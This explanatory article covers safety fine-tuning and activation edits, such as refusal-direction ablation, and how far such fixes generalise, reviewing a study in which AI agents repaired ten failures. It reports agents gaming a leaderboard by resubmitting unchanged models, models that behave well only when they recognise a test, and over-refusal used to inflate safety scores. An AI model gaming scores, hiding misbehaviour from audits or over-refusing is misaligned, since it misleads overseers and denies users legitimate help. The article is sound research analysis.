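# How safety fine-tuning and targeted model edits generalise to unseen failures

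## Two ways to correct a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. Because that text contains many racist jokes and invented facts, the model at this stage will continue either as fluently as anything else. Developers then put considerable effort into correcting the behaviour they do not want.

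Most corrections are either safety fine-tuning or targeted edits. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make the model behave more safely, using examples of good answers or people's judgements of which answers are better. In a targeted edit, a researcher looks for the numbers inside the model that go with the fault and changes them directly. A developer can usually show that either kind of fix works on the fault that prompted it. This doesn't show that the fix also works on faults nobody had noticed, which is perhaps more important for safety because the public will use a released model in situations its developers never tried.

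### Weights and activations

Weights are the numbers that training sets. A large model has billions of them, arranged in matrices, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh from each text. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each token, that is, a list of some thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write each layer as two additions. If h is one token's vector on entering the layer, then

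h_mid = h + Attn(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

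Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, classify methods for influencing a trained model by what they change: the weights, the activations, the prompt, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, or the rule for choosing each next token. A change to the weights is part of the model itself, while a change to the activations lasts only as long as extra code runs alongside the model. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, consider this need for extra code a practical drawback because fast serving systems are designed for a fixed computation.

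### Training on better answers

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gives each answer, token by token, a higher probability. The developer does this with gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (a number that is high when the model does badly on the examples), adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats.

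Writing answers is slow, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x, y). A common assumption in fitting such a network is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of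 2 gives about 88%.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without a limit the trained model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

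The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dispenses with the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing except the two models' probabilities:

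L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the answer people preferred (the winner) and y_l is the one they liked less (the loser). π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the frozen starting model. The function σ is the same as before, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. The constant β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model in the formula serves the purpose of the KL penalty.

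Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on a single comparison is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, with β = 0.1. The number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. It would fall by exactly as much if the preferred answer's probability stayed the same and the other's fell to a quarter of its original value. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each comparison changes the weights in proportion to how wrongly the model currently ranks the two answers, and that a cruder version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

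The loss depends on the weights only through the probabilities the model assigns to the answers in the preference data. Two models that assign the same probabilities to those answers have the same loss, even if they compute them differently and behave differently on every other prompt. Preference data therefore specifies which answers are better, but not which internal change will produce them. A model trained to refuse requests for burglary advice might rely more on a general representation of harm, or on a list of words such as "lock" and "alarm", and either would lower the loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about training in general: unless the training data includes labels for human concepts, a model develops whatever internal geometry minimises the loss on the task.

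The number of parameters a method changes has little to do with whether it counts as fine-tuning. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) leave all the original weights unchanged and train only 50 extra vectors, which they place in front of the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, this "patch" amounts to 0.003% of the parameters. They train it first to imitate a safer model and then with DPO. They report that imitation alone kept the text fluent but improved safety little, while DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text. The patch is still fine-tuning because the examples and the loss determine the values of its vectors.

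### Finding a direction and changing it

Targeted edits rely on a hypothesis, shared by many interpretability researchers, that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. For example, the further an activation vector extends along the direction for sentiment, the more positive the text.

Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on contrasting prompts and subtracting the activations. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then picked one of the resulting vectors by testing each on 32 more requests of each kind. Turner and colleagues use a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

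Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the model's activations h while it runs, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction. With a vector for weddings, Turner's team got the older model GPT-2-XL to bring up weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering. They chose the strength and the layer by trial and error.

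Ablation removes a concept's component from an activation, so the reading along the concept's direction becomes zero whatever it was before. For a vector r of length 1, h becomes h − (h·r)r, where h·r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose a toy model has two-number activations, with h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the component along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this result with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering with v = r and α = −1 would instead give (1.4, 0.2), whose reading along r is 1, because steering shifts every reading by the same amount, here −1.

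The toy model also shows how an edit can change a neighbouring concept. Suppose a second concept lies along (0, 1). Its reading was 1 before the ablation and is −0.6 after. A concept along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to r, keeps its reading of 1. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, and networks appear to represent more concepts than that, a condition called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower bound on the resulting overlap: for n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For three directions in a plane, this sum is at least 1.5. If they are evenly spread, any two have a dot product of −0.5, and ablating one removes a quarter of the squared length from each of the others. With thousands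 of dimensions the individual overlaps can be tiny, so an edit's effect on neighbouring concepts has to be measured in each case.

Ablation sets an activation's component along a concept's direction to zero, which can also be the wrong value. The component's average over ordinary text need not be zero, so the later layers may receive activations unlike any they were trained on. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

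A developer can make a change permanent by writing it into the weights. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, replacing it with W − r(rᵀW) stops it from writing anything along r. Arditi and colleagues prove that doing this to every such matrix has the same effect as ablating r from the activations at every layer. Sun and colleagues instead use the steering vector to decide which individual components should receive a small rank-one weight edit.

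Directions can come from probes as well as from contrasting prompts. A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model without changing the model's weights. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that probes take little enough compute for researchers to train one at every layer and find where a concept is easiest to read. Probes can also score well for the wrong reasons, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) checks for this by training probes on scrambled data and evaluating them on the real test set. Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change that information and observe the model's behaviour, which is why Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale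 of evidence about a concept.

With a probe, the researcher has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without names. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the first half as

c = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc is a matrix, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors, and c is a list of feature strengths much longer than h. A second matrix converts c back into an approximation of h. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises the total of the strengths, so that most entries of c end up at zero. The researchers behind *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to small models such as Pythia-70M. Each feature comes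 with its own direction, and people can often guess a meaning by reading the passages on which it is most active. Steering and ablation then work on a feature as on any other direction.

A wrong guess about what a feature represents can make an edit incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that seemed to track words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a separate feature for that word carried the information about its first letter. Ablating the "begins with S" feature would have left the concept intact for "short", and the feature's strongest examples would not have revealed this.

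### Training with a concept in view

Concept-guided training falls between the two families. It is fine-tuning that uses an internal concept, usually by blocking or penalising it during training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) trains an SAE on activations from clinical text, uses another language model to describe each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the prediction task or an artefact such as boilerplate, and then fine-tunes the model with selected concepts ablated. Gradient descent still finds the weights, but it cannot lower the loss by using a concept that has been removed from the activations. Concept ablation fine-tuning uses the same approach to keep a model from learning unwanted lessons from its training data. Other teams add a probe's output to the loss as a penalty, which training can lower either by removing the concept or by representing it where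 the probe does not detect it.

Correction methods range from those where examples alone determine the internal change to those where a researcher specifies most of it. DPO and the 50-vector patch rely on examples alone, and concept-guided training is somewhere in the middle. With an ablation written into the weights, the researcher specifies almost all of the change. No method is fully specified by the researcher, because a direction also comes from examples. If the harmful requests in a contrast set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the difference between their averages will partly reflect length.

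### Why a fix might reach beyond its examples

Developers hope that fine-tuning on varied examples will teach a model a general disposition. Early results from InstructGPT were encouraging but mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. They took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of "following instructions". The same training cut toxic output by about 25% when the prompt asked for respectful language, but brought no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias. It also lowered scores on several unrelated language tasks, a loss the team called an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced by mixing in more of the original training text.

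The loss does not prevent the model from learning a surface pattern of the examples. The KL penalty does not directly prevent this either, because the training procedure computes it only on the training prompts and so does not penalise drift elsewhere. Varied data helps by making surface patterns harder to find. For example, a list of suspicious words will not fit data that includes harmful requests in innocent vocabulary and innocent requests in alarming vocabulary. The formula does not show how much variety is enough.

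If the same internal component contributes to many failures, a targeted edit to it might repair them all, including those for which nobody has written an example. But the model may have another route to the same behaviour that the contrasting prompts never activated, and the edit will leave that route intact. The edit can also disrupt good behaviour that depends on the same component. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction to a Gemma chat model, it declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. According to Sun and colleagues, this is a general problem because steering treats every token and every part of the model alike, while a small and mixed set of components governs many behaviours. A push strong enough to have an effect is therefore likely to disturb unrelated behaviours.

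Working through a model's internal representations does not guarantee that a correction will generalise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team say they had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of data, because a person could understand what they relied on. This proved mostly false. The prediction was about reading concepts, and changing them may work differently, but the result weakens the assumption that what people can interpret will also generalise.

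Whether fine-tuning or a targeted edit generalises to unseen failures depends on whether the failures share a cause inside the model. If they do, a good edit would target that cause directly, and varied training would have a fair chance of strengthening or weakening it incidentally. If each failure has its own cause, a developer will have to find and correct them one at a time with either method.

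A failure is unseen if it is covered neither by the data used to make a fix nor by the scores used to choose it. Arif and colleagues trained their toxicity patch on one collection of prompts, then tested it on a held-out tenth of that collection and on a second collection. The held-out prompts show whether the fix still works when the wording changes, and the second collection is a harder test, but both still measure toxicity, which the patch was trained to reduce. Checking whether the patch also made the model less likely to flatter or deceive would have tested it on unseen failures. The condition on scores matters most for edits, because someone has to choose the layer and the strength α. Any behaviour whose score guided that choice is no longer unseen, even if no examples of it were used to compute the direction.

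A model that refuses every request will refuse the harmful ones that nobody thought of, but it is useless. Evaluations therefore need to measure selectivity as well as reach. Selectivity is how far a fix changes the target behaviour while leaving everything else alone. Most methods have a setting that trades one against the other, such as α, β or the number of training steps, so a comparison at one setting of each method can favour either method depending on which settings were chosen. Sun and colleagues deal with this by comparing how much each method improves the target behaviour when performance on ordinary tasks is equal.

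## How generalisation is tested: a study of ten failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study of repairs to ten failures in language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several tests to measure how far each repair generalised. They had AI agents make the repairs, because they mainly wanted to know whether agents can do this kind of research. The tests would be much the same if people had made the repairs, and they show how hard it is to keep a test separate from the work it checks.

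### Ten failures and their benchmarks

For each failure, a team of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the score on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Nine of the ten teams made about 150 to 220 attempts each. The agents could use fine-tuning, steering or any other method that produced new weights, but they could not train on benchmark questions or imitate a stronger model's answers. Another instance of Claude read the code before each attempt to enforce these rules.

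The study tested open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the team picked a model with a lot of room to improve and required its starting score on every safety benchmark to be between 0.05 and 0.9. The results therefore come from small models with obvious faults. A model that has already had extensive safety training would offer fewer easy gains.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. For each failure, the agents tried to improve on three to five scored benchmarks. They knew the names of these benchmarks and saw their scores, but never saw the test questions. A superficial fix is less likely to satisfy several benchmarks than one. The scored benchmarks for jailbreaks, for example, disguised harmful requests by adding a string of adversarial text at the end, using role-play, or rewording them. Each failure also had one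 hidden benchmark, whose name and scores the agents never saw.

For each failure, the table lists the model that Chen and colleagues repaired, the hidden benchmark and what was new about that benchmark. The last column gives the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the best method closed on the scored benchmarks.

| Failure | Model | Hidden benchmark | What is new | Gap closed |
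|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | Qwen3.5-2B | SYCON-Bench, false premises | Domain | 26% |
| Jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request) | Phi-4-mini | StrongREJECT | Domain | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in a document or tool output) | Qwen3.5-2B | InjecAgent | Domain and format | 79% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | Unseen MACHIAVELLI games | Scenario | 41% |
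| Deception (stating a known falsehood under pressure) | Gemma-2-2B | DeceptionBench | Domain | 82% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source does not support) | Llama-3.2-3B | SummEdits | Domain | 40% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | Two-person scenes with new occupations | Format and domain | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | European data-protection cases from PrivaCI-Bench | Scenario | 57% |
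| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | Domain | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | SciQ science questions | Domain | 39% |

### Scoring a repair

A gain of ten points means more on a benchmark where the model already does well than on one where it does badly. Chen and colleagues therefore convert each score into a closed fraction. For a benchmark b,

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

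where baseline_b is the untrained model's score and optimum_b is the best possible score, which is 1. A value of 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means the model got worse. If a repair raises one benchmark from 0.40 to 0.70, it closes 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 of the gap there. If it raises another from 0.60 to 0.62, it closes 0.02/0.40 = 0.05.

The arithmetic mean of these two fractions is 0.275. The agents were instead trying to maximise the geometric mean, the square root of 0.50 × 0.05, which is 0.158. (With n benchmarks, it is the nth root of the product of the fractions.) A repair that closed 0.275 of the gap on both benchmarks would have the same arithmetic mean but a higher geometric mean, 0.275. The geometric mean therefore favours repairs that help on every benchmark. Doubling the weak result from 0.05 to 0.10 would raise the geometric mean to 0.224, as would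 doubling the strong one from 0.50 to a perfect 1. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

This explains some of the low figures in the table. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one of its benchmarks and 33.3% on another, so it must have done far worse on the third to end up at 26%.

### New scenarios, new domains and new formats

Chen and colleagues required a hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks but use material from a different distribution, so that a method could not succeed by fitting the scored material closely. They distinguish three ways the material can differ.

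With a new scenario, the task stays the same but the situations change. The test for power seeking uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games in which a player can get ahead by acquiring power or harming others. Agents improved the model's behaviour on some of the games, and the hidden benchmark used others. A new domain means a different dataset. For hallucination, one of the scored benchmarks checks whether a model's answers stick to a given passage, while the hidden one, SummEdits, concerns whether a summary is consistent with its source. A new format changes the kind of task. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, InjecAgent, has the model act as an agent that uses tools, which none of the scored benchmarks did.

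Eight of the ten hidden benchmarks change the domain, and two of these also change the format. The power-seeking and privacy benchmarks change only the scenario, so success on them is weaker evidence of generalisation.

Requiring a shared mechanism limits what any of these benchmarks can show. Chen and colleagues give the example of deception, where a model may lie because a conversation puts it under pressure or because someone instructs it to. These mechanisms are different, so a fix for one need not help with the other. They deliberately left instructed lying out of the deception test because they wanted to know whether a repair was superficial. That aim is reasonable, but it means that the hidden benchmarks, like the toxicity tests of Arif and colleagues' patch, contain only new instances of a failure already under repair.

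### When a hidden benchmark stops being a test

The study used the hidden benchmarks in two ways. Chen and colleagues first ran the top method from each leaderboard on the hidden benchmark, and it beat the untrained model for all ten failures. This was a proper held-out test because the leaderboard rankings were based only on the scored benchmarks.

To choose one method per failure for further tests, the team took the leading methods on each leaderboard and kept the one with the highest hidden score. This made the hidden benchmark a validation set, meaning data used to choose between candidates. The chosen method's hidden score is likely to be somewhat too high, because a method that got lucky on those questions was more likely to be selected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a behavioural audit, which had no part in the choice, as the real test.

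The same bias affects the leaderboards much more strongly, because the winner is the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose that 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that each is tested on 200 questions. The standard error of each measured score is about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 59%. In practice, the errors will be correlated because all the methods are tested on the same questions, and combining several benchmarks evens out some of the luck, but the winner's score will still tend to be too high.

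Some of the agents exploited this. An automated monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One such attempt reached the top three of its leaderboard, though the team did not report it as a winning method.

Selection also makes it harder to compare the agents with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with an average of 20% for six human proposals. The 85% is an average over several runs that counts only the best method from each. The human proposals were first attempts, so the difference partly reflects how many attempts each side had. Chen and colleagues do not treat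 it as a direct comparison.

### Audits by conversation

In a behavioural audit, one model improvises a test of another. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for this, which researchers now use widely. A person writes a seed instruction specifying the kind of behaviour to look for. An auditor model then invents a scenario and plays it out with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, create imaginary tools and fake their results, write the target's system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

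Chen and colleagues wrote one seed for each failure and told the auditor to invent a fresh scenario rather than follow a known template. Conversations ran to one, three or five turns. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete help with something harmful scored 8 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

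Because the auditor writes new situations each time, an audit shares no scenarios with the benchmarks, but it has weaknesses of its own. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) cites a finding by Petri's developers that absolute scores are unstable across the default mix of seeds, while relative scores remain informative. A score of 5 means little by itself, but a fall from 8 to 5 on the same seeds is evidence of improvement. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor brings out can depend on the context the auditor starts with. It also notes that Petri began as a tool for finding harmful behaviour and was later used to measure how often such behaviour occurs.

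Conversation length may matter too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared audits of up to 30 turns with audits limited to 2 and 10. It suggests, without testing the idea, that a short conversation rarely builds enough pressure for a fine-tuned disposition to show. If so, the five-turn limit in the ten-failure study could have hidden both improvements and remaining faults.

### How far the repairs reached

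On the target models, the chosen methods had better audit scores than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the original target's size, both on the hidden benchmarks and in audits. In four of the ten cases, the larger model belonged to a different family, such as Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama. The team reran the same training method on each larger model, so this result is about whether a developer can reuse a method, and doesn't show that one repaired model behaves well in more situations.

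The audit gains varied a lot. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, using 100 three-turn conversations for each.

| Model or method | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
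| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The closed-fraction formula also applies to these scores, with 1 as the optimum. For prompt injection, the winner closed 6.6/7.7, or 86%, of the gap in the audit, similar to its 79% on the scored benchmarks. For deception, it closed only 1.8/6.5, or 28%, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two scales are not equivalent, since the audit judge scores each conversation by its worst moment. Still, a developer who had seen only the deception benchmarks would have thought the problem nearly solved, even though the model still behaved badly much of the time in the audit.

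For both failures, most of the audit gain came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and ranking higher than that added little or nothing. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may provide no more useful information once a method does moderately well on them, the small models and short training may have reached their limit, or audit results may keep improving steadily but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Small benchmark gains can also be misleading, since the deception method near the bottom improved on every scored benchmark, yet the audit rated it significantly worse than no training.

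Several scored benchmarks seem to be necessary. In a separate run, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that were not used to develop it. One of the paper's charts appears to show a gain of 69.4% on InjecAgent, so the method did carry over in one case, though nobody could have predicted which one.

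A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a more consistent result. Three teams of eight agents proposed 1,188 methods in total, with each team working on a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but when Chen and colleagues tried each team's best method on three unseen refusal tests, including one for harmless requests, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. The agents had the same tools as in the main study. They had one score to improve, and the methods they found improved little else.

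The team also tried a joint repair of a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. The result shows that a small dataset can raise an audit score on a capable model, but not how the checkpoint would do on anything else.

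### What the repairs cost

Each attempt also had to pass a capability check with three standard benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic and IFEval for following precise instructions, such as a length limit. The check disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's.

All ten winning methods passed but made the model worse at following instructions. The IFEval score fell by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Eight of the ten methods preserved general knowledge and seven preserved arithmetic, but the reward-hacking repair lowered the arithmetic score by 10 points. These figures don't fully support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

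The check missed the losses because it had little statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real drop. With IFEval's 200 prompts and an accuracy of around 75%, a 95% interval extends about 6 points in each direction, so two intervals separate only when the scores are about 12 or 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that nothing changed. Requiring the intervals to separate is stricter than necessary, since an ordinary test of the difference would detect a drop of about 9 or 10 points, and smaller drops with more prompts. The score also fell all ten times, which would happen about once in a thousand times if training had no effect on instruction-following and the results were independent.

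A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In the single-benchmark jailbreak runs, methods that exceeded the limit on unnecessary refusals had much better safety scores than those that stayed within it. On HarmBench, for example, they closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods within the limit. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The same trade-off appeared when agents spent a week on each of two bigger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, trying to improve ten kinds of safety behaviour at once. On GLM-4-32B, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale where 100 is perfect. A rejected method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved over-refusal.

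These joint runs give some evidence about whether repairing one failure makes another worse. On GLM-4-32B, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten behaviours, and significant losses on any of them were very rare. But all ten counted towards the score, so the agents had a reason to protect them. In the main study, each team worked on a single failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a repair could have caused a different failure without affecting the score.

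### Which methods the agents settled on

The agents could choose between training and editing, and mostly used the approach that dominated the published research on each failure. Of the methods they proposed for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mainly DPO. For jailbreaks, they combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction. Across the study, 56% of methods relied mainly on imitation and 28% on preference optimisation, while 24% added steering or another edit to the activations. The agents almost never used reinforcement learning, because it does not fit into 30 minutes on one processor.

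The sycophancy repair combined the two approaches. The agents used steering to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match the copy's probabilities. The training objective is a KL divergence, the same measure that limits drift in RLHF, but here it moves the model towards the less sycophantic copy. The trained model then works without steering.

Chen and colleagues tested how much each ingredient contributed by restricting what the agents could do. When the agents could choose their data freely but train only by plain imitation, the best method closed 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. Allowing a KL term raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions, which mainly meant allowing steering, raised it to 26.4%. This suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data. However, the team ran each condition only once and did not repeat the hidden benchmark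 or the audits for these runs, so nobody knows whether the ingredients that raised the score also helped the repair generalise.

The best deception method used only fine-tuning, on carefully designed data. The agents wanted the model to correct false statements in a prompt. A model trained only on false statements might learn to contradict whatever a user adds, so the agents paired each false statement with a true one in otherwise identical text. The model could get both right only by responding to whether the statement was true. About 55% of all the proposed methods used some kind of matched pairs, which guard against learning a surface pattern.

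These results are not a fair comparison of fine-tuning and targeted edits, because the agents chose methods by following the literature and the leaderboard. The best results for jailbreaks and sycophancy also came from combining methods.

### An earlier agent that wrote its own tests

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), which came out five months before the ten-failure study, describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent proposes hypotheses about what kinds of request cause the behaviour, each a small variation on an earlier one, and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each hypothesis. It uses 70% of the material for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a held-out test. The training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses, while the held-out test uses separate ones, for instance the most complicated or those least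 like the rest.

Splitting the requests by hypothesis is much better than splitting them at random, which would leave near-copies of the training examples in the test. But the same agent still made up the situations on both sides. The repaired Qwen-2.5-7B model failed 5.3% of the time on the agent's own held-out test for sycophancy. It failed 42% of the time on a sycophancy benchmark by other researchers, down from 68%. The two tests are not equally hard, so not all of the difference is a failure to generalise. The improvement on the outside benchmark is real but much smaller than the agent's own test would suggest.

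Zhang and colleagues also tried the sycophancy repair on Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost other abilities during training. The agent responded by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary material, and the failure rate fell by little more than 2 points. A fixed recipe from the Qwen experiments reduced Llama's accuracy on a demanding knowledge test from 46% to 12%. Recipes do not always transfer from one model to another, which makes the ten-failure study's success on larger models more notable.

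### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a repaired model goes through 300 trials without failing. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The trials therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass the same 300 trials 97% of the time, and it would fail about 100 times in a million conversations.

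Even the 1% bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. Testing a model in 300 conversations where a user presses it to deny a fact does not limit how often it will deceive someone while managing a company's email. More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound but not extend it to other kinds of situation. Chen and colleagues list rare and newly emerging failures as a problem for their approach, because agents have nothing to optimise when no benchmark exists. Anthropic similarly concluded, in an earlier study of automated researchers, that the bottleneck is now finding measures that agents can improve on without overfitting.

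Every test in a study may also miss some failures for the same reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, and that models with shared weights and training data may make more closely related errors than people do. Chen and colleagues reply that a benchmark, not a fallible person, judges the results in their study. This answers the objection well for the benchmarks but less well for the audits, because the agents, the auditor and the judge were all versions of Claude and may identify deception in similar ways.

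Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens all of these tests, because a model that can tell an audit from ordinary use may behave well only during the audit. Optimising against an audit could make this worse, since a method that teaches the model to recognise tests can get the same score as one that makes it safer. In the three joint repairs, where Petri supplied the score, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that increased signs of evaluation awareness. Their measure depends on what the model writes, so it would miss a model that recognised the test but wrote nothing to show it.

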